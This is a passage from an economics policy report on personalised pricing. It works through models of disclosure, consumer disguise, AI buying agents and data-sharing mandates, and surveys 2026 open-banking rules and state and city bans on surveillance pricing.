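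The firms in the field studies had much smaller gains to lose. In ZipRecruiter's second experiment, a notice would have wiped out the 10% gain over a uniform price if it had put off one in eleven of the employers who subscribed at personal prices. In the Liftago simulation, losing about 7% of the platform's profit would have wiped out the gain.

Customers do sometimes react this strongly to evidence that they have overpaid. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, cites a field experiment by Anderson and Simester (2010) on people who had recently bought an item that the seller later discounted. Those who saw deeper discounts placed 14.8% fewer orders over the following 28 months. The effect spread to other kinds of product and was largest among the most valuable customers. But these people saw a lower price for something they had already bought, which is much more vivid than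 a general sentence about algorithms.

Tests of notices are less encouraging. In an OECD laboratory experiment with consumers in Ireland and Chile, notices did little to help participants recognise personalised pricing and had no clear effect on what they bought (*The Effects of Online Disclosure About Personalised Pricing on Consumers*, 2021). Consumers may disapprove of the practice even if notices don't change what they buy. The FTC's statement quotes Priester and colleagues (2020), who found that consumers consider prices based on individual information less fair than prices for broader groups.

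Public anger can end a pricing practice without a disclosure notice. *Groundwork's President and CEO Reacts to FTC's New Personalized Pricing Enforcement Proposal* (2026), from the campaign group Groundwork Collaborative, credits "massive public backlash" with ending Instacart's price tests. The investigation had shown shoppers how much more some people were paying, which none of the three notices would have told them. But the prices were probably random, so the size of a backlash is a poor guide to how much a firm has used personal data.

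### Proving a little about oneself

A government can let buyers decide what a firm knows about them, instead of telling them what the firm knows. *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* (Ali, Lewis and Vasserman, 2023) studies this in a model where the firm's only data about buyers is what they choose to prove, and they cannot fake the evidence.

In the earlier market, values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and without any data the price is 0.5, consumer surplus is 0.125 per buyer and profit is 0.25. Letting each buyer either prove her exact value or stay anonymous doesn't help her, because the firm charges her that value if she proves it. Everyone who would pay more than the anonymous price therefore stays anonymous. If the anonymous price were below 0.5, the firm could earn more by raising it to 0.5, since every buyer who would pay that much is anonymous.

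However, the firm may benefit. Buyers with values below 0.5 lose nothing by proving them. If they all do, the firm sells to them as well and its profit rises to 0.375, while consumer surplus stays at 0.125. Buyers can also end up with no surplus. If the firm suspects that anyone who stays silent has a value close to 1, it will charge silent buyers close to 1, so proving one's value is no worse than staying silent.

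Buyers do better if they can prove a range. Suppose they can prove only which of the following bands they are in:

| Value | Share of buyers | Price | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.125 to 0.25 | 1/8 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| and so on, halving each time | | | |

The firm maximizes profit by charging each band its lowest value, because a higher price would lose too many sales. Everyone therefore buys, and consumer surplus rises to 0.167 and profit to 0.333, together the whole available surplus of 0.5. Nobody is worse off, since buyers in the top band pay 0.5 as before and the others previously bought nothing. Buyers in the top band don't have to prove anything, because the firm can infer their band when they disclose nothing.

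A buyer gains from disclosure by being vague. If her value is 0.3 and she proves only that it is between 0.25 and 0.5, the firm keeps the price at 0.25 to sell to the buyers in that range who would pay less than she would. Proving a narrower range, such as 0.25 to 0.3, would not help her if the firm assumed her value was at the top and charged 0.3.

Whether certificates help consumers depends on where the bands are set. If the only available certificate proves a value below 0.5, consumer surplus is 0.156, which captures most of the gain. If it instead proves a value below 0.7, and everyone who qualifies uses it, the firm charges them 0.35 and everyone else 0.7. Consumer surplus is then 0.106, less than with no certificate, because buyers with values above 0.7 would otherwise pay 0.5. Voluntary disclosure can therefore hurt buyers whose values are too high to qualify for a certificate.

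A student card or a pensioner's pass is a rough real-world version of such a certificate. To prove they belong to a finer band, buyers would need a trusted body to certify facts related to what they would pay, and the firm would have to lack better data of its own. Ali and colleagues find that the requirements are weaker when sellers compete, because even all-or-nothing disclosure can then help buyers.

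### Data that also improve the recommendation

Withholding data can hurt consumers, because firms use data to recommend products as well as to set prices. Ichihashi (2020), in *Online Privacy and Information Disclosure by Consumers*, studies a seller with several products that uses data in both ways.

For example, suppose a shop sells two products that cost nothing to make. A buyer values each product at 2 with probability 40% and at 1 otherwise, independently of the other. The shop recommends one product and sets its price. The buyer decides in advance, for instance through her privacy settings, how much her data will reveal about which product she prefers.

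| What the data reveal | Price | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| A hint, right 71% of the time | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Which product she prefers | 2 | 1.28 | 0 | 1.28 |

With no information, the recommended product is worth 2 to her only 40% of the time, so the shop charges 1. If her data reveal which product she prefers, that probability rises to 64%, and the shop charges 2. She does best by revealing just enough to raise it to exactly 50%, because she then gets a better recommendation and the shop still has no reason to raise the price.

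Now suppose the shop promises not to base prices on her data and fixes its price beforehand. She then reveals her preference in full, because a better recommendation can no longer raise the price she pays. The shop expects this and fixes the price at 2. Its profit is 1.28, and she gains nothing. Ichihashi shows more generally that a seller prefers to make this promise because people then share more, and that consumers are worse off as a result. Each person is right to share, given the price, but when they all share, a high price becomes profitable. A law against pricing on personal data would have the same effect in this example.

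The results depend on how much buyers benefit from a good match. They also assume that a buyer understands how her data affect prices and can choose exactly how detailed her disclosure is, which a yes-or-no consent button does not allow.

### Hiding, and passing for someone else

Zhang and Zhang assume that people do not manipulate the signals about them. This is less plausible for shoppers, because they can clear cookies, use another device or open a second account, and a shop can rarely fine them for it.

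Suppose the firm in the two-type example reads everyone's type perfectly from browsing data, but a high buyer can imitate a low buyer's browsing at a cost of k. The firm announces a menu for each signal and sticks to it. If the cheap version has quality q, a high buyer who imitates a low one gains q − k, so the firm has to leave her at least that much surplus to deter her.

| Cost of disguise | Quality of cheap version | High buyer's rent | Profit | Consumer surplus | Total surplus |
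|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.75 | 0.25 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 3.19 | 0 | 3.19 |
| 2 or more | 2 | 0 | 3.25 | 0 | 3.25 |

If buyers can disguise themselves for free, the signal is worthless, and the market returns to the ordinary screening menu. If disguise costs 2 or more, the firm can ignore the possibility. Between these extremes, partly effective privacy tools can do harm. As the cost falls from 2 to 1, high buyers still get no rent, but the firm makes the cheap version worse so that disguise isn't worthwhile. Buyers gain only when the cost falls below 1. No one uses a disguise in any of these cases, so a regulator could not conclude from low use of privacy tools that they have no effect.

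Being anonymous protects people less than passing for someone else. In the earlier market with values between 0 and 1, suppose the firm charges everyone it recognises their full value, and a buyer can become anonymous at a small cost of 0.05. People with low values won't do this, since they would gain nothing. If only those above 0.6 do, the firm charges anonymous buyers 0.6. Someone with a value of 0.62 then spends 0.05 to save 0.02, so she stops. The lowest value in the anonymous group rises, and the firm raises its price again. This continues until nobody finds anonymity worthwhile.

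If staying anonymous takes no money or effort, the anonymous price can stay at 0.5, as in the model of Ali and colleagues. It can also stay low if many people with low values are anonymous for other reasons, such as a dislike of tracking or a browser that blocks it by default. Privacy by default is therefore likely to protect buyers better than a right to opt out that takes even a little effort to use.

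*Strategy-proof Market Segmentation against Price Discrimination* (Kuang, Li and colleagues, 2022) analyses what happens when buyers can freely choose which group to join before the firm sets each group's price. Its example is Steam, an online games shop that sets regional prices according to the customer's internet address. A customer can get a poorer country's prices by using a virtual private network to disguise that address.

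Suppose 60 people would pay 2 for a game (high buyers) and 40 would pay 1 (low buyers). With a uniform price, the firm charges 2 and earns 120. Now suppose all 40 low buyers and 40 of the high buyers join group A, while the other 20 high buyers stay in group B. The firm earns 80 from group A at either price. If it charges 1, the 40 high buyers there gain 1 each. The 20 in group B would like to join them, but if one did, the firm would earn 82 from group A by charging 2 and only 81 by charging 1. It would raise the price, and the newcomer would gain nothing. The division is therefore stable, even though high buyers pay different prices in the two groups.

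Kuang and colleagues prove that, in every stable division of this kind, the firm earns exactly what it would with a uniform price. Buyers' surplus can be anywhere from its level under a uniform price to the most that any segmentation could give them, and no group of buyers is worse off. Free movement between groups therefore confines the outcome to the edge of the surplus triangle where the firm gains nothing from its data.

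This result is strong, but it doesn't determine where on that edge the market will end up, and the market may have no segmentation at all. It also requires the firm to charge everyone in a group the same price. A firm that could identify people despite the disguise would set a price for each of them. A firm that earns nothing from segmentation also has little reason to offer it, and may prefer to make switching harder by asking for a local bank card.

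Disguise is also less worthwhile when people must give accurate data to get a good service, so such data are harder to corrupt than browsing histories. During ZipRecruiter's experiments, employers had no reason to think that their answers about the job affected the price. An employer who learned of the link from a notice of the kind the FTC proposes could describe a full-time job as part-time in the hope of a lower price, but would then get the wrong applicants.

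### Software that buys on one's behalf

AI agents that shop for people could make it much easier for buyers to compare offers and disguise themselves from sellers. The agents can also leak information about the people they shop for, as in Alavi and Nozari's headphone experiment.

A buying agent may also help a customer by committing to refuse high prices. Suppose a monopolist knows that a product is worth exactly 100 to a customer, and her agent has fixed instructions to reject any price above 80. The monopolist can sell at 80 or not at all, so the customer keeps 20. If she were buying without an agent, her threat to reject a price of 95 would not be believable, because she would gain 5 by accepting. The agent's threat works only if the seller knows about the instructions and trusts that the customer won't override them. Xie's model of pricing agents and buying agents makes a similar assumption,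 that neither side can easily change its agent's instructions once the agents have their information.

Firm instructions can also block good trades. In Xie's model, the seller's agent promises to leave the buyer a certain share of the product's value, and the buyer's agent insists on a certain share. Each agent applies its share to its own estimate of the value, so they can fail to agree on a price even if the shares are equal. Suppose the product is worth either 50 or 100 to the buyer, with equal probability. The seller's signal is right 95% of the time and the buyer's agent's signal 60%, both signals point to 100, and both shares are 20%. The seller estimates the value at 97.5 and asks for 78. The buyer's agent estimates it at 80 and won't pay more than 64, so no sale takes place.

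If the seller can prove what its signal was, the agent's estimate rises to 98.3 and its limit to 78.6, so the agent accepts the seller's price without a reduction. Had the agent's own signal been low, its limit would have been 77.1 and it would still have refused. Xie distinguishes proof of the signal from proof that the seller's software followed its promised pricing rule. Proof about the rule can protect a buyer from a seller that secretly takes more than it promised, but it cannot settle a disagreement about what the product is worth. A notice on a web page provides neither kind of proof, since a shopper has to trust the firm.

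The model is not based on data. Sellers also may not provide such proof voluntarily, and Xie finds that they tend to offer too little when they ignore what buyers would save on their own checks.

Sellers may also try to block the agents. *Comparison Shopping Is Not a (Computer) Crime* (McSherry and Noble, 2026), from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, urges a federal appeals court to read America's main computer-crime law narrowly. If courts let shops use that law against comparison software, buyers could lose the easiest way to act on a pricing notice.

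## Would making the firm share its data help its customers?

A pricing notice helps a buyer find a better offer only if another seller is willing to make one. *Generative AI and Information Asymmetry* recommends data-sharing mandates, which are meant to produce such offers by letting rivals see what the firm knows about a customer. Rivals can then bid for her, which returns some of the surplus to her. In theory, this works when several sellers compete for people who would buy anyway. It can leave customers worse off when many of them have only one seller worth buying from, and it does nothing if there is no rival.

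### Two sellers on a road

The classic model comes from Thisse and Vives (1988), *On the Strategic Choice of Spatial Price Policy*. Sellers A and B stand at opposite ends of a road of length 1. Buyers are spread evenly along it, each wants one unit, and production is free. Travel costs t per unit of distance, so a buyer at distance x from A pays A's price plus tx, or B's price plus t(1 − x). Distance can also stand for taste, so that the buyers nearest A are those who most prefer A's product.

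Suppose neither seller knows where anyone lives, so each charges a uniform price. The buyer who is indifferent between them lives at

x = 1/2 + (pB − pA)/(2t).

A's profit is pA times this x, which is highest when pA = (t + pB)/2. B faces the same problem, so both charge t.

Now suppose both know where each buyer lives. To win a buyer in A's half of the road, B would cut its price to zero, its cost. She would then pay t(1 − x) in travel to B, so A can keep her at any price up to

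t(1 − x) − tx = t(1 − 2x).

That price is t for a buyer next to A and zero for one in the middle. The average is t/2, half the uniform price. Everybody still buys from the nearer seller, so total surplus does not change and buyers gain what the sellers lose.

If t is 10 and the product is worth 30 to every buyer before travel costs, the average price falls from 10 to 5 and consumer surplus per buyer rises from 17.5 to 22.5. A monopolist with the same exact knowledge would leave buyers with no surplus.

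### When only one seller has the data

A data-sharing mandate usually applies to a market where one firm knows more than its rivals. Rhodes and Zhou (2024), in *Personalized Pricing and Competition*, assume that uninformed firms post prices first and informed firms respond with personal offers, since firms with better data often have faster pricing software too.

Suppose only A knows where buyers on the road live. B does best by charging 5, which keeps the quarter of buyers nearest to it and earns it 1.25 per buyer on the road. A sells to the other three quarters at an average price of 7.5 and earns 5.6 per buyer on the road. Each seller would earn 5 if neither had the data and 2.5 if both did. So each earns more with the data whether or not the other has it, but both would earn more if neither had it. Thisse and Vives likewise find that both sellers end up price discriminating, even though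 they might earn more with uniform prices.

A would not share its data voluntarily. Sharing cuts the sellers' joint profit from 6.9 to 5, so B could not pay enough to make up A's loss. Requiring A to share would raise consumer surplus from 20 to 22.5. It would also raise total surplus slightly, because A would stop poaching buyers who live closer to B.

On this road, buyers benefit from A's data even before A shares it, but that depends on how tastes are distributed. Suppose instead that half the buyers prefer each product, and that the extra amount they would pay for their favourite follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10, so many preferences are weak and a few are strong. Without data, both sellers again charge 10. If only A has data, B still charges 10, while A charges the buyers who prefer its product 10 plus that extra amount, or 20 on average. Those buyers lose 10 on average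 and the others gain nothing, so consumer surplus falls by 5 per buyer, and sharing the data restores that amount.

Rhodes and Zhou find the same pattern in simulations with other distributions. When most people would buy in any case, buyers do worst if only some firms have data. Requiring firms to share data then helps buyers as a group, though some still lose. In the exponential example, 37% of the people who prefer B would pay more than 10 once B also had the data.

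When firms compete, the price a buyer gets depends on how much more they value one product than the next best, so someone who would pay a lot for either product gets a low price. The buyers who lose are therefore not necessarily the richest.

### When the rival extracts too

So far, everyone has bought something. If the product is worth less to buyers on the same road, some of them buy nothing at uniform prices, and the answer changes. Each pair in the table gives consumer surplus first and the sellers' joint profit second, both per buyer on the road.

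| Value before travel | Share who buy without data | Neither has data | Only A has data | Both have data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | all | 17.5 and 10 | 20 and 6.9 | 22.5 and 5 |
| 8 | 80% | 1.6 and 3.2 | 0.45 and 4.4 | 0.9 and 4.6 |
| 6 | 60% | 0.9 and 1.8 | 0.45 and 2.7 | 0.1 and 3.4 |

When buyers value the product at 8, sharing A's data doubles consumer surplus but leaves it well below what it would be if neither firm had data. When they value it at 6, sharing removes most of the surplus they still had. For example, a buyer who lives 0.2 from B would have to spend 8 on travel to reach A, which is more than the product is worth to her, so A cannot compete for her at any price. B charges her 3 without A's data and 4 with it, so sharing reduces her gain from 1 to zero.

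Rhodes and Zhou show that this reversal is general. If production costs are high enough, or the alternative to buying is good enough, each firm is nearly a monopolist over the people who want its product, and buyers lose as more firms get data. In the simulations with two firms, giving both firms data hurts buyers once the share of people who would buy nothing at uniform prices passes about 18 to 29%, depending on how tastes are distributed.

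Buyers are more likely to find a good match when there are more firms, but it can take several firms before sharing the data helps them. In one set of simulations, giving every firm the data hurts buyers when there are up to two firms under one distribution of tastes, and up to six under another. If tastes are exponentially distributed, it hurts buyers however many firms there are, as long as some people go unserved.

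The table also shows why a regulator should be cautious when firms offer to share data. At a value of 6, sharing raises the sellers' joint profit from 2.7 to 3.4, so B could buy the data at a price that benefits both sellers, even though their customers would lose. *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (2026) proves that, in its model, competing firms can always find a sharing contract that makes all of them better off. That model concerns data for training the firms' machine-learning models, not estimates of what individuals would pay, so the contract may also improve the products. But a regulator can't tell from the firms' agreement alone whether customers gain.

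### Collusion, privacy and the incentive to collect

Sharing data could make it easier for sellers to avoid competing. On the road where the product is worth 30, if A and B each stayed out of the other's half, they could charge 27.5 on average instead of 5 and leave buyers no surplus. This arrangement lasts only if each seller can tell when the other poaches a customer, which a common pool of current customer records and prices would make easier. A system that sends one customer's records to one rival at her request would help much less.

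Sharing also gives more companies access to personal data. In the same road example, sharing is worth 2.5 to the average buyer. If she would pay more than 2.5 to keep her data from a second company, sharing makes her worse off.

A firm that has to share its data may also collect less. A gains 0.6 from data that only it has, but loses 2.5 if B gets the same data. If A knows about the mandate in advance, it will prefer not to collect any data, and consumer surplus will be 17.5 instead of the 20 it would have been without the mandate.

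Companies make a version of this argument themselves. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026) describes a meeting about open financial data in Kenya, where representatives of banks and telecoms companies objected to sharing data they had spent heavily to acquire. In an earlier session, audience members had said open data could succeed only if Safaricom, the dominant mobile-payments company, lost its monopoly. A bank generates most of its transaction records by running accounts, so it would probably keep producing them even if it had to share them. A sharing mandate is more likely to discourage spending on surveys, price experiments and prediction models.

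### When a marketplace holds the data

The data often belong to a marketplace where other companies sell. Liu, Lu and Wang (2026), in *The Source of Data Value*, study a platform that takes a commission on sales and can also sell customer data to two competing sellers. They distinguish between a seller buying the data to raise its revenue and buying them because it fears that only its rival will have them.

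The road with a value of 30 illustrates the fear. If both sellers buy the data, each one's revenue falls from 5 to 2.5. But a seller that refuses while its rival buys gets only 1.25, so each would still pay up to the difference, 1.25 before commission, for the data. The platform loses commission as prices fall, but it still profits from selling the data if its commission rate is below one third.

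A rule that the platform must offer the data to both sellers changes nothing here, because a seller who refuses still faces an informed rival. The rule removes that threat only if it prevents either seller from getting the data unless both do. Then neither will pay, and the platform withholds the service. Buyers lose the price competition that the data caused, and their surplus drops from 22.5 to 17.5, leaving privacy costs aside.

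The same rule can protect buyers in a market with unserved customers. Liu and colleagues work through a case in which 73% of people buy without data. The figures below are rescaled to a travel cost of 10.

| | Share who buy | Consumer surplus | Platform's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data | 73% | 1.33 | 0.40 |
| Everyone on the platform must give data | 30% | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Same, but both sellers get the data or neither does | 73% | 1.33 | 0.40 |
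| People can refuse and buy anonymously | 100% | 1.45 | 0.85 |

Compulsory collection drives away people who dislike giving up their data, but the platform still earns more because the sellers pay out of fear. The equal-access rule ends the data service and restores the original outcome.

Letting buyers refuse to disclose their data works better still in this case. If only one seller had the data, that seller would take any benefit, and a buyer who disclosed would only lose privacy. So nobody discloses to a lone informed seller, and sellers have nothing to fear from turning down the platform's data. The platform can then profit only from data that raise sellers' revenue, which here means data that bring in new customers. But when everyone would buy anyway, the right to refuse can leave buyers worse off than if sellers had no data at all, because sellers may raise the price for those who stay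 anonymous.

This result changes the usual argument for mandates, because giving more sellers access to the data does not guarantee that any of them will use it. The effect on buyers depends on what happens if the platform stops supplying the data. The model assumes that sellers have no other source of data and that everyone minds disclosure at least a little.

### When there is no rival

In the two-type example, the monopolist charges the high buyer 9 for a product that costs 4.5 to make. Publishing its estimate of her type would not lower the price unless another firm could supply the product. A rival with the same product and costs could win her business without the estimate, by offering everyone a price of 5. If a monopoly rests on a patent, a network or large fixed costs, sharing data does not remove that cause.

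Data can still matter to a firm deciding whether to enter a market. Rhodes and Zhou show that when every firm can set personalized prices, an entrant earns exactly what it adds to total surplus, so the efficient number of firms enter. If entry continues until profits are zero, buyers as a group do better with personalized prices than with uniform ones. But the number of firms must be a whole number, and if the market has room for only one, buyers can be better off with a uniform price.

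The case for sharing is strongest when some customers cost more to serve than others. Suppose half of borrowers are safe and cost a bank 5 a year to lend to, while the other half are risky and cost 15. Only a borrower's current bank can tell which type they are. If a rival offers everyone a loan at 10, the average cost, the current bank undercuts it for the safe borrowers, and the rival loses 5 on each risky borrower it is left with. The rival therefore has to charge 15, which lets the current bank charge safe borrowers almost as much. If the rival gets the bank's records, competition cuts the price for safe borrowers to 5, while risky borrowers still pay 15.

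Safe borrowers who keep their records private may also pay 15, because lenders will suspect that people who don't share are risky. Risky borrowers would benefit if no lender could tell borrowers apart, because everyone would then pay 10.

### What happened when banks had to share

Open banking lets customers share their bank records with other companies, often under a government mandate. The main study is by Babina, Bahaj and colleagues (2024), *Customer data access and fintech entry*. According to Columbia Business School, three of the researchers collected data on 168 countries, found that 49 had adopted open-banking policies, and scored how comprehensive each policy was. In a draft from April 2022, Babina, Buchak and Gornall found that venture capital investment in financial technology companies (fintechs) rose by 50% after adoption, and by more where the policy was more comprehensive.

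Babina and colleagues find that countries are more likely to adopt these policies if their consumers trust fintechs. Investors may prefer those countries anyway, so the policies may not have caused the whole 50% increase in investment. More investment also doesn't necessarily mean lower prices for customers.

Using British data on individual customers, Babina and colleagues find that open banking helped consumers get financial advice and credit, and helped small and medium-sized businesses start borrowing from fintechs. They estimate the effect on welfare with a model calibrated to data. In the model, sharing benefits everyone when companies use the records to give advice. When lenders use the records to assess borrowers, more lenders enter, but, as in the loan example, some borrowers pay higher prices, which offsets part of the gain. These are the borrowers who cost more to serve or who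 value privacy.

The study supports the claim that sharing brings in competitors. It is weaker evidence about personalised pricing, because lenders use the records mainly to predict whether a borrower will repay, not to estimate the most she would pay.

### Records or predictions?

The European Union has two broader laws. Since March 2024, the Digital Markets Act has imposed data duties on the platforms that the European Commission designates as gatekeepers, such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet. Three of them matter here:

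- Users can have the data they provide or generate transferred to another company, free of charge and continuously.
- Businesses that sell through a gatekeeper get the data that their own sales and customers generate there, with the customers' consent where the data are personal.
- Google has to offer rival search engines its data on searches and clicks on fair terms, after anonymising personal data.

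A shop on Amazon can therefore see its own customers' records but not those of other shops' customers, and rivals cannot use anonymised searches to bid for a particular person. The first duty comes closest to the road model, but only for people who ask for the transfer.

Since 12 September 2025, the Data Act has let users of connected products such as cars, farm machines and smart appliances obtain the data those products generate and have it sent to another company, for example an independent repair shop. The recipient may not use the data to develop a competing product. The law covers raw and lightly processed data, and its preamble excludes information that a company infers from that data with further investment. A carmaker therefore need not share its estimate of what a driver would pay for a service contract. The Digital Markets Act has no equally clear exclusion, but its duties refer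 to data that users provide or generate, not to a platform's predictions about those users.

The American rule on financial data rights, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued in October 2024, also mainly covers records. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data* (2025), it would make banks with at least $850 million in assets, and some other companies, share 24 months of transactions, account terms and personal account information when a customer asks. The recipient could use the data only as reasonably necessary to provide the service the customer requested. The underlying statute exempts confidential commercial information, including the algorithms behind risk scores.

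Leaving out predictions matters less than it may seem, partly because an account's terms include its price. A firm that prices each customer individually reveals much of its estimate through that price. Rhodes and Zhou also find that rivals don't need to know everything the firm knows. If people's values for different products are unrelated, average prices are the same whether each firm knows only what a customer would pay for its own product or also knows what they would pay for its rivals' products.

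But a rival still has to turn the records into its own estimate. ZipRecruiter needed its random-price experiment to do this, and none of these laws requires a firm to share the results of such a test. A large competitor would probably know how to use one customer's records, but a small entrant may not.

### The stalled American rule

The American rule is not in force. A bank and two banking associations sued on the day the CFPB finalised it, and the agency, under new leadership, has since called the rule unlawful. The CFPB's *Personal financial data rights* page records that a federal court suspended the compliance dates on 29 October 2025. Dodd Frank Update's *Court grants CFPB request to stay data privacy rule compliance dates* (2025) reports that the suspension lasts until a year after the lawsuit ends. The first deadline, 1 April 2026, passed without effect.

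The CFPB sent a proposed replacement for its open-banking rule to the White House for review in August 2026, but the contents were not yet public (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review*, 2026). Experts expected either banks or fintechs to sue, depending on what the new rule said about fees (Berry, *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle*, 2026).

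Americans already share a lot of financial data without the rule. By 2024, at least 100 million had authorised another company to see their accounts, according to the Congressional Research Service. The dispute is largely about who pays for this access. The 2024 rule banned fees, but JPMorgan Chase told the intermediaries that pass on its customers' data that it would start charging them. The highest fees were reportedly for payment companies, which compete with the bank's profitable card business. In September 2025 the bank agreed a pricing structure with Plaid, one of the largest intermediaries, but the amounts were not published.

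Banks have costs to recover, since secure connections are expensive to build and run. But a fee can also weaken the competition that sharing is supposed to create. In the road example, suppose B pays A a fee of 2 for each customer it wins with A's data. B will no longer charge less than 2 to win a buyer near A, so A can charge every such buyer 2 more.

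## What do limits and bans on personalised prices do?

A government can limit how a firm uses its data even where no rival could make a better offer. In 2026, several American states and cities passed such laws, mostly for groceries. These laws can restore some of the protection that buyers had when firms could not tell them apart, but they can also end discounts for people who would not buy at the ordinary price. Which effect is larger depends largely on whether the law allows personal discounts, and on whether the firm would still sell to those people if it had to charge everyone the same price.

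### What the rules forbid

Rules on personalised prices fall into five kinds, and some laws combine several of them:

- **Any price based on personal data.** Bills in New York State and New York City cover nearly all consumer goods and services.
- **Surcharges only.** Maryland lets a grocer use personal data to lower a price but not to raise it.
- **Personal prices for certain goods.** New Jersey and Seattle restrict them for groceries.
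- **Certain data.** British home and motor insurers can base a price on a customer's risk, but cannot charge more because the customer has stayed for years.
- **Unequal treatment of protected groups.** American lenders must offer the same interest rates to black and white borrowers with the same expected cost of default.

The table shows where the main American measures stood in early December 2026. Connecticut has also enacted a ban.

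| | Status | Covers | Maximum penalty per violation | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland | In force since 1 October | Food from large shops and delivery services | $10,000, then $25,000 | Attorney general |
| New Jersey | Signed 23 July, mostly in force from August 2027 | Groceries and household goods | Damages, plus penalties under the state's consumer fraud law | Attorney general and consumers |
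| New York State | Passed in June, still unsigned in mid-November | Nearly all goods and services | $5,000, then $20,000 | Attorney general |
| Seattle | Signed 5 October | Groceries from large chains and delivery services | $3,000, then $10,000 (August draft) | City attorney and consumers (August draft) |
| New York City | Passed 12 November, awaiting the mayor's signature | Nearly all goods and services | $1,000 | City consumer agency |
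| California | Missed the deadline to reach the governor | Retail goods | Not enacted | Not enacted |

Maryland's law is the narrowest. The Maryland General Assembly's *Protection From Predatory Pricing Act* (2026) applies only to food shops of at least 15,000 square feet and delivery services, and only to food exempt from sales tax. It also forbids these businesses to use data about protected characteristics, such as race, to deny a customer an advantage others get. According to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026), the attorney general must first send a warning and allow 45 days to fix the violation, and shoppers cannot sue. A shop can therefore personalise prices until it gets a warning, then stop, and pay no fine.

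The New Jersey Legislature's *Fair Price Protection Act* (2026) forbids using personal data to raise or lower the prices of groceries, cleaning products, cosmetics and pet food, apart from exempted discounts and differences in cost. According to Skadden (2026), it is the first such state law that consumers can enforce in court, including through class actions. The act also bars new use of electronic shelf labels for a year while a state agency studies them, though shops can keep the ones they have (PYMNTS's *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels* (2026)).

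The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) would replace the state's disclosure notice with a ban, and would also forbid firms to collect personal data for surveillance pricing. It exempts insurers and prices based on creditworthiness, two areas where some customers cost more to serve than others. Smalley's *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (2026) reports that supporters fear the governor could sign the bill and still weaken it through an unusual amendment procedure. New York City's council passed its own bill by 44 votes to 5, and intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 891* (2026) lists it as on the mayor's desk.

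Seattle's council approved its law by 7 votes to 2 (KIRO 7, *City of Seattle votes to ban grocery retailers from using personal data*, 2026). The law bars large grocers from basing prices on information such as employment status, browsing history or chatbot conversations (Lynch, *Seattle Mayor Wilson signs first-of-its-kind grocery pricing law*, 2026). The August draft (GeekWire, *Seattle weighs ban on surveillance pricing at grocery stores*) applied to grocers with at least 20 shops worldwide and to delivery services such as Instacart. It required them to keep records of prices and discounts for three years, which would let the city compare what different customers paid.

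California's bill nearly passed. California State Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading* (2026) calls the April version a "blanket ban" on retailers' use of identifying information to set personal prices. The Senate approved an amended version by 22 votes to 14 on 31 August, but the Assembly still had to agree to the changes (LegiScan's *CA AB2564* (2026)). Gizmodo's *California's Surveillance Pricing Bill Misses Deadline to Advance to Gov. Newsom's Desk* reports that the bill missed the deadline to reach the governor, that the next session begins on 7 December, and that it is unclear whether the bill will return.

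### Discounts from a higher list price

All these measures allow some discounts, and grocers already personalise prices through discounts. GeekWire reports that Kroger and Albertsons send individual digital coupons to members of their loyalty schemes, and that no one has yet shown electronic shelf labels offering individual prices. So a law that bans personal surcharges but allows personal coupons may change little.

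Suppose a product costs nothing to make, and shoppers' values for it are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The shop knows exactly the most each member of its loyalty scheme would pay and can send each one a coupon. Non-members pay the list price. The law forbids charging anyone more than the list price.

| | List price | Profit | Consumer surplus | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personal discounts | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
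| Everyone is a member, list price stays at 50 | 50 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Half are members, shop chooses the list price | 67 | 33.3 | 5.6 | 11.1 |
| Everyone is a member, shop chooses the list price | 100 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

If the list price stays at 50, the coupons harm nobody, because they go to people who would not have bought at 50 and everyone else pays the same as before. But the shop has a reason to raise the list price, because it can still use coupons to keep the members who would refuse to pay more. If everyone is a member, it sets the list price at 100 and uses coupons to charge each person the most they would pay, which is perfect price discrimination even though nobody pays more than the list price.

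Non-members keep the list price down, because the shop loses some of them when it raises that price. If they make up a share s of shoppers, the most profitable list price is 100/(1 + s). An individual shopper loses nothing by joining in this example, since members never pay more than the list price. But each new member gives the shop a reason to raise the list price for everyone.

Maryland's act exempts promotional offers, loyalty benefits and prices for customers who agree to provide data. It bars a "higher" price without defining the normal price it is compared with, so it seems to allow this strategy.

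New Jersey has a test for genuine discounts. The discounted price must be below one that the shop recently offered in its regular business, and that earlier price must not have been a fiction designed to make the discount look good. This test catches a shop that advertises a list price of 100 just to cross it out. It may not catch the list price of 67 in the table, because a third of non-members really pay it.

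New Jersey lawmakers also loosened the rule on loyalty schemes shortly before passing the bill. An earlier version required schemes to give all members "uniform pricing benefits". The final version requires benefits under uniform terms and conditions, and allows coupons based on an individual's purchases. Two members could therefore get different coupons under the same published terms.

New York's bill has tighter limits. A shop could base a discount on a customer's purchases from that shop, but could not combine them with other data such as browsing history. The shop would have to disclose that it uses purchase history and offer the discount to everyone who meets the published conditions. It could not use purchase history to raise the list price for a particular customer.

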